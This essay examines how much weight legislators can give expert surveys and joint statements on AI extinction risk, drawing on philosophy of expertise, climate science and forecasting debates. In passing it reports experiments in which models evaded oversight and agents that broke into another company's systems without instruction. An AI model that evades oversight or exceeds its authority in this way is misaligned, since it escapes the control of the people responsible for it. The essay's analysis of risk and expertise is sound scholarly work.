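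The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that an opinion can be additional evidence even when it depends on someone else's, contrary to the usual view. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked the answer first, his agreement is some evidence that it is correct. If he only considered whether Beth was good at logic, his copying is still evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, his agreement adds nothing, but then he wasn't thinking as rationally as Beth, and Lackey's claim is only about equals. By this argument, a researcher who signs a warning because Hinton signed it may still be telling the legislator something useful, since the researcher probably knows more than she does about how good Hinton's judgment is.

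Barnett grants much of this but thinks it still matters whether equally reliable people formed their opinions independently. In his example, one person judges the sex of chickens by their head movements and millions of people judge it by their strut, and both methods are right 90 percent of the time. If the one person says a bird is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should consider the two about equally likely, because the millions all applied the same method to the same bird. Barnett's rule is that a further opinion adds no evidence if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you already had.

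His rule is useful for interpreting a list of signatures. Russell had been warning the public since 2014, so his signature on a 2023 warning was predictable and gave outsiders much less new evidence than Bengio's did.

### Is there a consensus based on knowledge?

Experts can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, recalls a 1956 report on atomic radiation in which leading American geneticists presented a united front, although they disagreed seriously about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and believed the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

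Miller argues that outsiders may rely on an expert consensus when the experts' knowledge is the best explanation for it. He thinks this is likely under three conditions, each a matter of degree: the experts share standards of evidence and basic terms, varied lines of evidence seem to agree, and the experts are socially diverse.

AI researchers have few shared standards for judging danger. Experts can share standards without agreeing about everything; physicists still dispute what quantum mechanics means, but they all use the same equations. AI researchers have common methods for scoring a model on a test, but none for calculating whether a model that nobody has built will escape human control. Many don't share the vocabulary either. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that only a fifth of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence.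 Field also says the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with each camp calling the other names.

Apparent agreement on a forecast can depend on how the question defines its terms. On the prediction site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with this forecast because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. For the same reason, they thought it had little importance for policy.

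Miller's warning about evidence comes from medicine. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. They kept agreeing for several unrelated reasons. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had little reason to promote a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

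The reassurance researchers offered in 2015 seems to be somewhat weak evidence that advanced AI would be safe. Memories of the AI winters, a distaste for science fiction and, for some, an employer's interests all inclined researchers to reassure the public, and would have done so whether or not advanced AI was dangerous. The limited abilities of the software at the time were better evidence, but mainly about the near future.

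By 2026 several kinds of evidence indicated that AI was improving fast, including benchmark scores, the length of the tasks that models could finish, and new mathematical proofs. Evidence about danger was more mixed. Experiments in which models evaded oversight, and that summer's break-ins, supported the people who were worried, while institutions' slow adoption of technology and engineers' long record of fixing faults supported those who weren't. The evidence is more consistent on a narrower claim, that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that claim in 2025, and *AI 2027* did too.

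To show why diversity matters separately, Miller imagines that many different kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, and that you then learn tobacco companies supported every one of them. The studies still agree, but you would trust them much less. In AI, companies build nearly all the largest models, and donors who worry about extinction have paid for much of the research on it. Concern about the danger is shared by people with little else in common, such as Chinese professors, Hinton, who has retired, and engineers who still work at Anthropic. But people who organize joint statements mostly hear from those who already agree. Anonymous surveys reach a more varied group, whose members agree much less about the size of the danger.

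By Miller's standards, researchers have no consensus on the probability of extinction, though they come much closer to agreeing that safety research deserves more attention.

### What AI researchers are experts in

Kahneman and Klein began as opponents, one known for studying experts' errors and the other for studying their successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed on when an expert's intuition deserves trust. The expert needs an environment with regular patterns and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock traders can't develop a similar skill at picking shares, because any public clue to a share's future is already in its price. Conditions are about as bad for long-term political forecasting.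 Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are usually expert in only some of their tasks. An auditor may be excellent at reviewing unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Professionals often don't notice when they move from a task they have mastered to one they haven't, and their confidence is not a reliable guide for them or anyone else.

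AI researchers are most reliable when they talk about building systems, because they can change a design, run it and soon find out whether it works. A legislator therefore has good reason to believe them about what a model can do and how they made it.

Forecasting progress is harder, because the results take years to arrive and the technology changes in the meantime. When Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI in 2012, more than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years away. A date that stays about twenty years off probably reflects how people make predictions more than any knowledge of the technology. Forecasts of measurable results a year or two ahead have a considerably better record.

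A researcher may get no useful feedback on their judgments about AI's effects on society, and much of the relevant knowledge belongs to economists, lawyers and security specialists. When Hinton gave his mistaken advice about radiologists in 2016, he was an expert on neural networks but not on hospitals. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggests polling experts to estimate the probabilities that decisions about AI depend on, and says that answering such a poll requires a background in several fields, not just AI.

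An estimate of the chance of human extinction depends on how capable AI becomes, what goals it ends up with, who deploys it and whether governments react in time. Evan Hubinger was speaking within his expertise when he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but his estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that everyone dies went well beyond his expertise, and would have gone beyond anyone's. Kahneman and Klein's point about the need for feedback applies to intuition, though. A careful argument can be sound even if its author has had no feedback, so legislators do better to ask researchers for their reasons than for their probability estimates.

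### The comparison with climate science

Many people's idea of scientific consensus comes from climate change, where agreement followed decades of measurement. Charles Keeling began his continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air in 1958. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess the published research. In 1990 those scientists would not yet say they had clearly detected human-caused warming, but by 2021 they called it unequivocal that humans had warmed the climate. They had separate evidence from thermometers, ice cores, satellites and ocean measurements, and they could explain the warming with physics largely known in the nineteenth century.

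This fits Miller's conditions closely. The University of Queensland's *Knowledge Based Consensus* (2015), a short text on a Danish climate site, repeats all three conditions and tells readers they can be confident that a consensus that meets them is correct. Miller claims only that such a consensus is likely to be based on knowledge.

In AI, the prominent declarations came before the formal scientific assessment. Hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement about extinction twenty months before the first full International AI Safety Report came out, and the report's contributors still disagreed about loss of control. Anyone who cites those signatures as if they were an IPCC finding greatly overstates the strength of the evidence.

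The comparison with climate scientists is unfair to AI researchers in some ways. Climate scientists agree most firmly about what caused the warming that has already happened. They are much less sure how bad the worst outcomes could be, which is closer to what people ask about AI. Comparable measurements of AI taking control from people would come too late to be useful. AI also changes so quickly that an assessment may be out of date within months.

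One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also pointed out that climate modelers can compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but that AI has no such baseline. Companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a product people will buy. Two researchers who both put the risk at 10 percent may therefore be assuming quite different amounts of safety work, and a legislator cannot use either figure to work out how much a particular law would reduce the risk.

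### Should a disputed probability guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no past event is similar enough to base an estimate on. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, even though nobody has observed one, because they have data on thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how companies and governments will behave.

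That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The experts and superforecasters had spent months trying to persuade one another, with prizes for success, but few changed their minds.

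Forecasters' track records can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. That could badly mislead a government about a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million probability. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

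Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, anyone who wants burdensome restrictions on AI has to justify the risk estimates behind them. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these figures are guesses, but they don't seem to apply that criticism to some of their own. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. Another of their readers objected that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low, and that governments should check that a policy still helps if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who did use the estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. When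 the institute later scored the tournament's questions on AI progress, it found that the superforecasters had underestimated that progress more than the experts had. This weakens the case for discounting the experts, though it doesn't show that they were right about extinction.

The other side thinks that a legislator doesn't need a reliable probability. *Big bang, low bar* proposes that the bigger the possible damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. By the principle in *The basic argument for AI safety*, even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to warrant urgent research and precautions. Bengio made a similar argument to Canadian legislators. He said that since researchers disagree about which future is coming, public policy should fund efforts to get a clearer view of it and make sure to avoid catastrophic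 futures.

*But experts don't all agree about the risks*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the disagreement is a warning sign. Almost every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, whereas the three most famous deep learning researchers are split two to one on the risks of AI. Experts in a mature technology don't disagree this much about how a machine will behave. Immaturity in a field is normally reassuring, because people who can't agree on the basics can't build anything powerful. AI companies can still build powerful systems, because training a neural network doesn't require anyone to understand the result.

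Some arithmetic supports the case for precaution. Suppose half of the experts put the risk at 10 percent, the other half put it at 0.01 percent, and a legislator has no idea which half is right. She should then estimate the risk at about 5 percent, so the disagreement hardly reassures her. Even if she is 95 percent sure that the lower estimate is right, she should still put the risk at about 0.5 percent, which is about fifty times that estimate.

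The same arithmetic would let anyone frighten a government by announcing a high enough probability. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether you would worry if they predicted an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. You wouldn't, because they would have no evidence. The worried experts therefore have to show that their estimate deserves some weight, by explaining how the disaster could happen and pointing to signs that it might. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought there was little evidence about AI that could change anyone's mind. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems without being told to. Those agents are much weaker than the systems people fear, but the break-in is still some evidence, and there is nothing comparable for the alien prediction.

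A government that favors precaution also has to decide which precautions to take. Outside testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers impose a small enough burden that people who put the risk at 0.1 percent and people who put it at 10 percent can support the same law. A long pause or a ban would delay AI's benefits and might concentrate power in a few hands, so the size of the risk matters a great deal in deciding whether to impose one. Surveys and lists of signatures can't establish the size of the risk well enough to settle that decision on their own.

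### Following the experts of 2016

Someone who trusted the researchers quoted most often in 2016 would have been right not to panic when AlphaGo won and right to believe that no machine was about to take over. Andrew Ng's warning about jobs would have led them to expect upheaval within a couple of years, which was too soon. They would also have thought that research on controlling AI could wait, perhaps for centuries, and they would have been unprepared for ChatGPT.

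A reader of that year's AI Impacts survey would have had a better sense of whether the danger deserved attention. Nobody can yet say whether the median estimate of 5 percent was good, because both optimists and pessimists would mostly have expected ten years without a catastrophe. The survey's capability forecasts were good for games but bad for mathematics.

The headline date of 2061 for high-level machine intelligence would have misled this reader most, because respondents gave only a 50 percent chance that such machines would exist by then. They also gave a 10 percent chance by 2025. The machines did not arrive by 2025, but a government that had planned for that possibility would have begun work on safety research and rules several years before GPT-4.
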